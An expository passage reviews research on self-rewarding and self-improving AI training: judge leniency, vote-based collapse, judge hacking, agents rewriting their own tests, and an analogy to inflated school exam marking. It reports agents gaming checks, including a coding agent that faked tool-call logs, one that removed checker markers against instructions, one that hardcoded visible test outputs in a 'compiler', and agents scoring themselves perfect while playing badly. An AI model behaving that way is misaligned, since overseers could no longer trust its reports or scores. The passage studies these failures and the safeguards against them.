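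More than two thirds of the final gap existed before any training. Qwen3-4B already judged these answers leniently, and training widened the gap by 0.23.

The bound itself says very little, since no score can exceed 1 and the gap therefore can't exceed $1-a$ for any test. Zhou makes a bolder prediction from it by putting in the accuracy from before training, which works only if training doesn't lower accuracy. In the four settings that Zhou compares, the prediction held:

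| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Predicted maximum gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, a GSM8K variant, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The table also shows that the main result depends on Zhou's set-up. Qwen3 normally solves grade-school problems easily, so Zhou made it answer in a terse format without reasoning, which kept accuracy low. When allowed to reason, the model was right about 80% of the time and the gap shrank to around 0.1. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the model rated its own answers slightly too low.

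Low accuracy can also occur naturally. On recent programming problems, a small Qwen3 model that was allowed to reason solved 30%, and its self-score was 0.275 too high before any training. Developers would most like to use self-training on problems that a model can't yet solve reliably, where this overestimate has the most room to grow.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to be more careful didn't help much. When Zhou instructed it to solve each problem itself and reject if uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the proposed one, and to accept only if the two matched. The share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%. Zhou used the same model both times, and it could always see the answer it was judging.

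The difference lies in what a wrong answer needs to get through. An ordinary judge reads a solution that looks sensible and may let that solution steer its own calculation. If the judge has already committed to an answer, a wrong answer passes only if the judge has independently made the same mistake. Let $g$ be the judge's own accuracy on the problems that the other answer got wrong. Then

$$f \le 1-g$$

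The judge solved about 93% of the problems by itself, so $f$ should be at most 0.07. The measured $f$ was lower because two wrong answers to an arithmetic problem usually differ. The careful judge's $f$ of 0.719 is about ten times this limit, so its supposedly independent solutions must have depended on the answer it had been shown.

Zhou also tried hiding the other answer completely until the judge had solved the problem, with much the same result. When this version was used as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This kept wrong answers from inflating the self-score, but the model's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

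The experiment's design also helped. Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning and got about 20% right, but as a judge it could solve 93% of the same problems. A model that answers and judges under equal conditions would be about equally accurate in both roles, and probably less accurate as a judge on the problems it had just got wrong, so $1-g$ would be at least about as large as $1-a$. It would also tend to repeat its own mistakes. Zhou notes that the method needs a judge that can solve the task and whose errors are largely independent of the model's.

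In a programming experiment, committing to a solution before judging didn't help a judge that wasn't good enough. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote sixteen programs for each problem, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. When the model judged its own programs, committing to a solution first widened the gap from 0.588 to 0.637, because most of its solutions were wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same method narrowed the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. The method also needs answers that a program can match exactly, which essays and advice don't have.

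### Real gains from self-judging

A year earlier, *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) had reported that models could learn from their own judgments. The judge was a copy of the model, Qwen 2.5 7B, that stayed fixed during training. One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With a carefully worded judging prompt, self-judged training improved performance by about 20%, the same as training with a program that checked the arithmetic.

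Three less explicit prompts failed in the same study. The judge's verdicts were good at first, but the model then learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and the self-score rose and diverged from the true score. Simonds and colleagues had arrived at the working prompt by repeatedly revising it to reduce false acceptances. The model trained without reference answers, but the researchers needed an outside check to tell which of the four judges was reliable.

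On integration problems, the judge wrongly accepted about 10% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected about 10% of right ones. The model's actual accuracy at the start was 54%, so the formula above gives a gap of $0.46 \times 0.1 - 0.54 \times 0.1$, or about −0.01, and the two kinds of error almost cancel. The model kept improving despite the noise, although the rate of false acceptance rose slowly. In a further experiment, the model also wrote its own practice problems and reached 43% on an MIT integration contest whose qualifying paper has only twenty problems. Simonds and colleagues describe this result as an 8% improvement on the base model.

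These results are compatible with Zhou's because the judges had very different error rates. Zhou's judge accepted 65% of wrong answers from the beginning. Checking a Countdown answer takes a line of arithmetic, and checking an integral means differentiating it, but checking a word problem often means solving it again. When checking is much easier than solving, a model may be able to judge answers to problems it can't reliably solve. The quality of the judge mattered too. With GPT-4o as the judge, a different 7-billion-parameter model went from 50% to 67% on the contest, although GPT-4o scored only 42%. Simonds and colleagues found GPT-4o much harder to fool than the small judges, but left open whether judges improve faster than the models that exploit them.

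### Voting instead of grading

A model can also reward itself without writing a verdict. It answers the same question many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards every attempt that gave it. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 32 attempts per question. On two sets of training problems, the method at its peak did about as well as training with the correct answers.

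On a third set, of more than 17,000 harder problems, performance rose just as fast at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The self-assigned reward jumped as performance collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text that ended in the same final answer whatever the question. If a model always gives the same answer, its answers always agree with one another, so it gets the maximum reward.

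The initial rise in performance can occur without the model learning anything new about any question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that this kind of training pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose that on 70 questions out of 100 the most likely answer is correct and comes up 60% of the time, while on the other 30 the correct answer comes up only 20% of the time. Accuracy starts at 48%. If the model learns to give its most likely answer every time, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model now always gets the other 30 questions wrong.

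*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) found the same rise and fall across rewards based on voting and on the model's confidence. How soon the fall came depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched correctness, and less on engineering choices. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training in which the reward is the probability the model already assigns to an answer. These guarantees don't cover training in which the model judges answers by writing a verdict.

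My invented example stops at 70%, so it doesn't explain a collapse into one answer for every question. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes this collapse to coupling between problems, where an update that strengthens an answer to one question can also strengthen it on others. In its experiments, removing the component that the updates shared prevented collapse, and restoring it made collapse return. Collapse also got worse with more training problems, which fits a finding by He and colleagues that small training sets avoid it even when the model's initial preferences are all wrong.

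That last result is a reason not to dismiss majority votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that a wrong vote can still push training in a useful direction, though it treats when such training works as an open question. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), ignoring the questions on which the majority was wrong kept performance stable, but this requires knowing which questions those are. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) claims that it is possible to predict before training which questions will lead the model to settle on a wrong answer. The simplest protection, suggested by Shafayat and colleagues, is to stop training when accuracy peaks on a small set of questions with known answers. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several more elaborate safeguards and notes that the reward in all of them still depends on the model's own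 distribution of answers.

### How far a judge can be fooled

Some judges are much easier to exploit than others. The reason may be the gap in ability between the judge and the model being trained, or it may be the judge's ability alone. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared these explanations by training two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K against eight judges, in twelve pairings. The judges were separate models and stayed frozen throughout training.

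Training used GRPO, a method in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. Wang measured a judge's quality before training by its AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The *fooled fraction* measures how much of the judge's remaining resistance training has removed:

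$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

where $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start. A value of 1 means that it now accepts them all.

$h$ tended to settle at a lower level when the judge was better, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between the judge's AUC and that level. In runs with the smaller model, $h$ settled at 0.98 for a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.82 for one with 3 billion and 0.37 for one with 7 billion. Size wasn't a reliable guide across model families. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, $h$ settled at 0.67 for the Llama judge and 0.85 for the OLMo judge.

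Results on speed were less clear. In one comparison that Wang specified in advance, the judge in the pairing with the larger ability gap was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which contradicts the idea that a wide gap protects the judge. But twelve pairings are too few to formally distinguish the two explanations. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, so the study provides little evidence about weak judges of strong models.

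The pairing closest to self-judging was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained against a judge of the same size and family. After 150 steps, the judge accepted 99% of answers to test questions, up from 78%, but accuracy had fallen from 61% to 43%. When rewarded for correct answers instead, the same model gained about 5 points in accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy fell further, from 33% to 2%, when it was trained against a weak OLMo judge that came to accept every answer. The resulting gap of 0.98 between acceptance and accuracy is far above the 0.67 that Zhou's prediction would allow from the starting accuracy, because training destroyed ability that the model already had.

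The answers that the judges wrongly accepted were mostly ordinary, fluent mistakes. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the best judge in the study accepted the answer.

### Which loophole comes first

Other exploits don't resemble solutions at all. Some judges accept a lone opening bracket, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of these exploits a model would use first. Their judges still accept such responses, even though they are given the correct answer and so have an easier task than Zhou's judges.

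The prediction combines how often the model produces a pattern before training, $\hat p$, with how often the judge accepts it, $f$. With $N$ answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded examples is

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\, f$$

Their runs used 256 answers per step. A trick that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge half the time would be rewarded about 5 times per step. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and fools the judge 90% of the time would be rewarded about once. Training strengthens only what the model does, as Turner's argument about reward also implies, so the first trick should spread sooner even though the second exploits a worse flaw in the judge.

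Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in 36 runs with seven judges. A loophole took hold in 12 runs, and each time it was the one with the highest exposure. It was the flaw that the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those 12. In six further runs, designed so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different loopholes, the prediction from exposure was correct every time.

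Exploitation happened only on hard problems. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share $q$, GRPO gives each accepted answer a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

Early in training, the judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, which gives a weight of nearly 1.9. They accepted nearly two thirds of the answers to easy problems, which gives a weight of about 0.7. A trick that works therefore changes the model more when most honest attempts fail.

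These predictions depend on knowing the loopholes in advance. Lyu and colleagues had first trained the model to produce the fourteen patterns, because on its own it produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, too rarely for one to become common. A fluent arithmetic mistake of the kind Wang found would not be on their list.

Exposure also predicts only which trick the model adopts first. Once most of the model's answers use that trick, another answer that uses it scores no better than average, so training reinforces it little. A second trick that the judge accepts more often can then take over, provided the model still produces it occasionally. In three of four runs that started with one common trick and another that the judge accepted more often, the second had replaced the first by the end of training.

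## What happens when an agent rewrites its own code and its own tests?

In self-rewarding training, a model's judgments can drift as its weights change, but its instructions for judging stay the same. The Breakout agent can rewrite its tests directly, because tests.py is one of the two files it edits. Guo and colleagues ran this kind of loop with seven language models on five Atari games and tracked how well each final policy actually played.

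### High self-scores, poor play

Each run started with a weak policy and a first set of tests, and lasted ten rounds. The table covers the unprotected runs, in which the loop accepted every new pair. It gives the final policy's average score in the hidden evaluation, with the agent's self-score in brackets.

| Model | Breakout | Space Invaders | Ms. Pac-Man | Pong | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
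| Random play | 1.7 | 148 | 307 | −20.7 | 68 |
| Human reference | 30.5 | 1,669 | 6,952 | 14.6 | 42,055 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 (0.94) | 310 (0.96) | 204 (0.97) | −21.0 (0.91) | 110 (0.71) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 (0.91) | 282 (0.86) | 1,572 (0.81) | −16.2 (0.90) | 71 (0.70) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 (0.77) | 137 (0.92) | 364 (0.88) | −21.0 (0.83) | 0 (0.75) |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 (1.00) | 70 (0.92) | 345 (0.92) | −21.0 (0.96) | 80 (1.00) |
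| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.0 (0.92) | 0 (0.95) | 180 (0.93) | −21.0 (0.92) | 0 (0.96) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 (1.00) | 270 (0.96) | 550 (1.00) | −21.0 (0.96) | 100 (1.00) |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 (1.00) | 272 (1.00) | 879 (1.00) | −21.0 (1.00) | 0 (1.00) |

All 35 self-scores are at least 0.70, yet 15 of the policies did worse than random play. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in every game, including Pong, where it lost every point, and Seaquest, where it scored nothing. The self-scores don't rank the policies either. Kimi and Doubao both finished Breakout with a self-score of 1.00, but Doubao's policy scored more than three times as much.

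The count of 15 makes the results look slightly worse than they are, because six of the 15 are in Pong, where random play scores only 0.3 points above the minimum of −21. The hidden evaluation also made the controls unreliable, so even careful tests might have overrated a policy. But that seems unlikely to explain a score of zero in Seaquest, where random play earns 68.

### Never finding a good policy, or losing one

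Guo and colleagues identify two failures behind these numbers. In a *failure to discover*, the agent never finds a good policy but still gets full marks on its own tests, so it has no reason to try anything different. In a *failure to retain*, the agent finds a good policy but later replaces it with a worse one, and changes its tests to match the new policy's mistakes.

One unprotected Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows the second failure. True performance rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. The pass rate on the agent's own tests stayed near 1.00, so the agent had no sign of the drop to 7.5 or the recovery.

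Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to overwrite useful strategies, whereas stronger ones are more stable but misjudge the conditions of real use. Their figures give only mixed support for this. In a separate set of unprotected Breakout runs with four models, GPT-5.5 fell further from its peak (17.0 to 7.5) than DeepSeek did (18.0 to 12.2). MiniMax lost only 2.3 points, but its peak was just 3.6.

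Neither failure requires explicit gaming, as Guo and colleagues stress, although the scores alone can't rule it out.

### Why stricter tests didn't help

An obvious remedy is to stop the agent from weakening its tests. Under the *monotone* rule, the agent could only make its tests stricter. Under the *discriminative* rule, a candidate had to beat a trivial baseline, which should expose tests that anything would pass.

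Neither rule raised the average true score on Breakout. Across six models with three runs each, it averaged 9.1 without protection, 7.3 under the monotone rule and 6.1 under the discriminative rule. Under each rule, four of the six models scored lower than they did without protection, though Kimi improved from 5.4 to 11.7 under the monotone rule. With so few runs, the apparent harm may be due to chance. But the final self-scores stayed between 0.78 and 1.00 under both rules, so the tests still weren't detecting bad play.

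Under the monotone rule, tests can become stricter and still test the wrong thing. An agent that believes the controls always work can comply by adding twenty harder checks, all with working controls. The rule could also do harm by preventing the agent from removing a mistaken check. Requiring a candidate to beat a trivial baseline can let through one that is much worse than the incumbent. If the incumbent scores 18 in Breakout and random play scores 1.7, a candidate that scores 5 passes despite losing most of what the agent had achieved. Neither rule compares the candidate with the incumbent under conditions that the agent didn't choose.

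### The sealed audit

Guo and colleagues' own remedy makes that comparison. They call it the *Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop*, or SEAL. The agent keeps its own tests, but a sealed audit decides which version survives. In Breakout, the audit is a fixed set of hidden game episodes, and it needs neither a human judge nor a second language model. One round works like this:

1. The agent submits a candidate policy and candidate tests, $(\pi', T')$. The loop rejects them if they fail basic validity checks.
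2. The candidate's tests run on the candidate policy, and the loop logs the self-score for later analysis.
3. The loop plays the incumbent and the candidate on the audit episodes and records their average scores, $b = A(\pi)$ and $c = A(\pi')$.
4. It calculates a tolerance, $\delta = \max(\delta_{\min}, \rho|b|)$, where $\rho$ is a fixed fraction and $\delta_{\min}$ a fixed minimum.
5. If $c \ge b - \delta$, the candidate pair becomes the incumbent. Otherwise, the loop restores the old policy together with its old tests.
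6. The agent learns only whether the loop accepted or rejected its proposal.

Suppose $\rho$ is 10%, $\delta_{\min}$ is 1 and the incumbent scores 14 on the audit. The tolerance is then 1.4, so the loop accepts any candidate that scores at least 12.6. This makes it less likely that a good candidate is rejected by chance, but small losses can add up because the loop compares each candidate with the current incumbent, not with the best version so far. If it accepts a candidate that scores 12.6, the next could pass with about 11.3, and the one after that with about 10.2.

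The secrecy keeps the agent from tailoring its policy to the audit episodes, and the one-word answer gives it no number to optimize. The experimenters also measured true performance on different episodes from the audit's, so selecting on the audit couldn't directly inflate the reported results.

The next table gives the true Breakout scores. Each entry is the mean of three runs, and the number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst scores.

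| Model | Unprotected | Monotone | Discriminative | Gate using own tests | SEAL | SEAL, audit scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 4.5 ± 3.1 | 3.0 ± 2.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 3.9 ± 1.9 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
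| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 9.3 ± 2.1 | 8.5 ± 6.1 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | 11.7 ± 3.2 | 7.9 ± 1.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

SEAL had a higher mean than the unprotected loop for all six models. If SEAL made no difference, this would happen only one time in 64. The size of the gain for any one model is much less certain. Doubao's mean rose from 19.1 to 35.1, but the reported spreads imply that at least one unprotected run scored 31 or more and at least one SEAL run scored below 18. Gemini is the only model whose spreads guarantee that every SEAL run beat every unprotected run.

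The last column gives results when the loop showed the agent the audit scores after a rejection. The mean was lower than under ordinary SEAL for five models and the same for DeepSeek. Doubao's mean fell from 35.1 to 12.7 and GPT-5.5's from 15.2 to 8.3, while the other three dropped by 2 to 3.4 points. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a visible audit score becoming a new target. Doubao, which had the largest drop, also had the most erratic results, so the harm from revealing scores is plausible but not well measured. Five of the six models still had a higher mean with visible audit scores than with no protection.

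### How much does the audit add?

SEAL both gives the loop outside evidence and lets it keep the incumbent when a candidate looks bad. The gate based on the agent's own tests also lets the loop keep the incumbent, so comparing it with SEAL should isolate the value of outside evidence. The table above isn't a fair comparison, because the conditions didn't all have the same number of proposals.

Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller Breakout comparison in which every condition had the same number of proposals. It covered the models DeepSeek, Gemini, MiniMax and GPT-5.5. The means below are rounded.

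| Condition | Final true score | Highest true score during the run | Lost after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 7.7 | 14.6 | 6.9 |
| Gate using own tests | 13.9 | 14.4 | 0.5 |
| SEAL | 15.4 | 15.7 | 0.4 |

The gate using the agent's own tests achieved about four fifths of SEAL's gain. All three conditions reached similar peaks, but the unprotected loop then lost almost half of its peak score. Most of the benefit came from being able to reject a new version and keep the current one. SEAL's remaining lead of 1.5 points came almost entirely from slightly higher peaks, which may be luck. DeepSeek did slightly better with its own tests.

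In the larger experiment, the same four models averaged 10.1 with their own tests as the gate and 18.3 with SEAL. SEAL's lead of about 8 points shrank to 1.5 when the number of proposals was equal. Some of that change could be chance, since these were separate runs, but the smaller comparison is fairer.

Guo and colleagues conclude that reliable self-improvement needs at least one acceptance signal outside the agent's control, but their comparison doesn't establish this for Breakout. They also prove a limit on gates that use only evidence the agent can see. That limit matters when good and bad candidates look alike to the agent, and here the agent may have been able to distinguish some of them with its own tests. Almost any method of limiting accepted changes may also have worked. None of the conditions rejected candidates at random, so the experiment can't show how much information the agent's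 tests contributed. MiniMax's results show the risk of relying on those tests, which rejected nothing while the policy lost 1.4 of the 3.0 points it had reached.

In three other games, Guo and colleagues compared SEAL only with the unprotected loop. SEAL had a higher mean score in nine of the twelve comparisons, tied in two, and did slightly worse in one. With SEAL, DeepSeek's Ms. Pac-Man score rose from 204 to 1,092 and GPT-5.5's Space Invaders score from 272 to 640. One of the nine gains is doubtful, because the paper gives GPT-5.5's unprotected Ms. Pac-Man score as 779 in one place and 879 in another, and SEAL's 801 is higher than only the first. Both ties were in Pong, where DeepSeek and MiniMax stayed at −21 and never found a good policy for the audit to preserve.

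A longer DeepSeek run on Breakout shows two further limits. SEAL accepted two early versions and then rejected all 19 later candidates. Those rejections seem justified, since the candidates scored 5.7 to 8.0 on the audit while the incumbent scored 12.7 to 14.2, but they also mean that the agent had stopped improving. The second acceptance was a mistake, because true performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8 even though the audit score rose from 12.7 to 14.2. The audit uses a small set of hidden episodes, which is only a proxy for true performance. True performance then stayed at 13.8, not far above the unprotected run's final score of 12.2.

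### Agents that can't rewrite their tests

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that rewrites its own code but not the language model inside it. They measured the results on a fixed benchmark of programming tasks, replacing Schmidhuber's requirement of proof with experiments.

The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, chooses a feature to add and writes it into its own code. The new agent then takes the benchmark and joins the archive if it works. The agents can't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. (A later system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets the evaluators evolve as well.)

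After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the evaluation, up from 20.0%. It had gained better tools for viewing and editing files, and it made several attempts at each problem and picked the best. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the fifty tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of the gain was therefore luck or overfitting, as expected under regressional Goodhart, but most of it was real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had played no part in its selection.

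The same system cheated when the researchers gave it a different target. When its context became very long, the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model inside the agent sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, describes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* how the model faked a log of successful unit tests. Because the log became part of its context, the model later treated its code as having passed.

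Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix the problem of faked tool use. They inserted markers whenever a tool really ran, so a marker in the model's own text meant the model had imitated a tool. Each version attempted three tasks and received a score from 0 to 2. It earned full marks if the model never faked tool use and made a real tool call every time it ran. They hid the checking functions from the agents.

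Over 150 rounds, one version reached a score of 1.67 by reducing the faked tool calls. Another scored a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers the checker looked for. According to Sakana AI, the agent had been explicitly told to leave the markers alone. A loop that kept only the highest-scoring version would have chosen this one. The researchers caught the tampering because the archive records every code change.

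Hiding the checker from the agents didn't keep the test fixed, because its evidence passed through something they could edit. Hiding it probably still helped, since Zhang and colleagues found that agents hacked more often when they could see the checking functions. This is one small experiment, but its result is consistent with the leaked audit scores in Breakout.

### Gaming a test that stays fixed

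A test can become misleading as an agent works towards it, even if nobody changes the test. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a study from the company Weco AI, measured this in two kinds of programming task. The study was presented at a workshop on recursive self-improvement at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

In the first kind of task, an agent tried to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. It could see how fast each kernel ran alone, and the researchers privately measured whether the kernel also sped up the training of a whole neural network. In the second kind, the agent designed algorithms for problems such as scheduling and packing. It saw how its algorithms scored on a few cases, while the researchers scored them on the full set. They counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the private one didn't.

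By that standard, 73.8% of the kernel results and 46.8% of the algorithm results were hacks. On kernels, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points after ten search steps to 57.8 after a hundred. The easy real gains seem to come early, and later steps increasingly produce changes that help only in the isolated test.

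These agents improved kernels and algorithms but, despite the study's title, did not change their own code. The increase therefore comes from the same agent searching for longer. The count also does not measure intent, since an honest optimisation that happens not to help in a larger program counts as a hack.

The researchers then asked the model to review its own search history for signs of reward hacking. On kernels, a review after a randomly chosen 15% of steps reduced hacking from 78.5% to 61.5%, but reviews after 10% or 20% of steps didn't reduce it. A review after every notable improvement lowered the rate to 59.1% on kernels but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on algorithms. These results are too uneven for self-review to be a reliable safeguard.

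*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), also from Weco AI, gave coding agents 30 larger programs to write, from a small parser for data files to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that check features one at a time. Hidden tests check combinations of the same features. A reference program passes both sets. The difference between the two pass rates is a score gap, although people, rather than the agents, wrote the visible tests.

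Agents from every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores, though none eliminated the gap. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, but length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search steps didn't reliably reduce the gap.

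One agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which its own "compiler" used to produce the right answers. This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

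Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two scores a reward hacking gap, but an honest programmer who struggles with large systems would produce the same pattern, since combining features is harder than building them one at a time. Showing the agents more combined tests narrowed the gap for one database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it for the C compiler by 25 points. For some tasks, the agents probably lacked the ability as well as the incentive to write a sound program.

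A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, and almost all of the difference came from faulty programs that it should have rejected. The suite used in development contained only valid programs, so it didn't test whether the compiler rejected faulty ones.

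### A lineage that hacked less

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) reports a contrasting result from AIDE², another Weco AI system, in which an agent's code does change from one version to the next. An outer agent rewrites the code of an inner agent, which then attempts a set of AI research tasks. The inner agent sees a public score as it works, but whether the new version is kept depends on a private grade on hidden data.

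In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, and the final agent also beat the original on four outside benchmarks. The researchers then tested three versions on kernel optimisation, which hadn't been among the selection tasks. Across 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, they counted a hack if the kernel ran more than 2% faster alone but crashed or lost over half of that speed-up in real training. The original agent hacked in 55% of the combinations, the version from step 47 in 39%, the final version in 32%, and the company's human-designed agent in 39%.

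The earlier rise from 26.4 to 57.8 points came from comparing short and long searches by the same agent, whereas the new figure compares different agents after 20 steps each. The two results are consistent because a later version could hack less than its ancestor after 20 steps and still hack more as its own search continued.

The evidence for the decline is fairly weak. The percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 hacks out of 38, and all three agents come from one lineage. The rate also doesn't show whether the final agent found more real speed-ups or fewer speed-ups of any kind, since either would lower it.

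The private grade is the most interesting possible explanation. It decided which rewrites were kept, but the inner agent saw and optimised only the public score, so rewrites that improved only that score were less likely to be kept. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the incumbent on the public score, and a loop that relied on that score might have accepted them. This setup resembles SEAL, although AIDE² gives its outer agent the private grades as numbers, which SEAL deliberately withholds.

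A simpler explanation is that the final agent includes a reminder in every code-writing prompt that a hidden evaluation will score the solution and that robust approaches are better. That could reduce hacking on kernels without any deeper change. A new rule against lucky one-off scores can't be the cause, because when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the outside benchmarks, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They don't know which rewrites lowered the rate, and they didn't test the first explanation by running a version of the loop that selected on the public score.

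The final agent also added a patch that prevented a fault in its own evaluation. Without the patch, a single failed case on one task crashed the hidden scoring script and spoiled the result for every other case. The patch made the score more accurate, but it probably also raised the agent's grade, and it showed that the agent's code could affect a scoring process meant to be out of its reach.

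## What happens when an organisation sets and marks its own tests?

Schools and banks were assessing their own work long before coding agents were, and in a few cases the records are good enough to measure how far the results drifted. In New York, teachers marked the exams that pupils at their own schools needed to pass to graduate. In Germany, large banks estimated the risk of their own loans, and those estimates determined how much capital the banks had to hold. In both places the rules changed at different times for different tests, so researchers could compare self-assessment with an alternative under similar conditions. Researchers can't yet make such a clean comparison for AI developers that use a model to help build and assess its successor.

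### Marks just above the line

The Regents exams are New York State's school-leaving exams, scored from 0 to 100. In the 2000s, pupils at public high schools had to pass five core subjects. A score of 65 in each earned the main diploma, while 55 earned a lesser one that the state was phasing out. The state wrote the questions and the marking instructions, but teachers at the pupil's own school marked the exams, including the essays.

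Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million core exams that New York City pupils sat between 2003 and 2010. A single generous mark is undetectable in data like this, but thousands of them distort the distribution of scores. Pupils can't aim for exactly 65, because only the markers have the chart that converts raw points into final scores. The number of papers should therefore change smoothly from one score to the next. But far fewer papers than expected scored just under 55 or 65, and far more scored at or just above those marks.

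To measure the dent, Dee and colleagues set aside the scores near each pass mark, fitted a smooth curve to the rest, and used it to predict how many papers should have received each score. Let $F_s$ be the actual share of papers with score $s$, and $\hat F_s$ the predicted share. They estimate the share of inflated papers as the average of the shortfall below the line and the surplus above it:

$$\hat\beta=\frac{1}{2}\Big[\sum_{s\ \text{just below}}(\hat F_s-F_s)+\sum_{s\ \text{at or just above}}(F_s-\hat F_s)\Big]$$

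Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 papers between 60 and 64 and 200 papers at 65, but the real count is 600 for each. Then 400 papers are missing below the line, and there are 400 extra on it.

By this measure, markers had pushed about 6% of all core exams over a pass mark. Among exams scored close enough to a pass mark for a small increase to matter, the figure was 44%. The rate varied a good deal between schools, but it was not near zero in any sizeable group of them.

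Schools were told to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, but correcting honest mistakes is unlikely to explain the gap in scores just below the pass mark. Dee and colleagues point out that the corrections would have had to go only upwards, and only as far as the pass mark. In the English exam, one extra essay point is usually worth four points on the final scale, so honest corrections would have moved some papers from 60 to 64 and partly filled the gap there. Instead, the gap at 64 was, if anything, slightly larger than at the scores below it. The city's younger pupils also sat tests with important pass marks, but the state marked those centrally, and their scores show no such gap.

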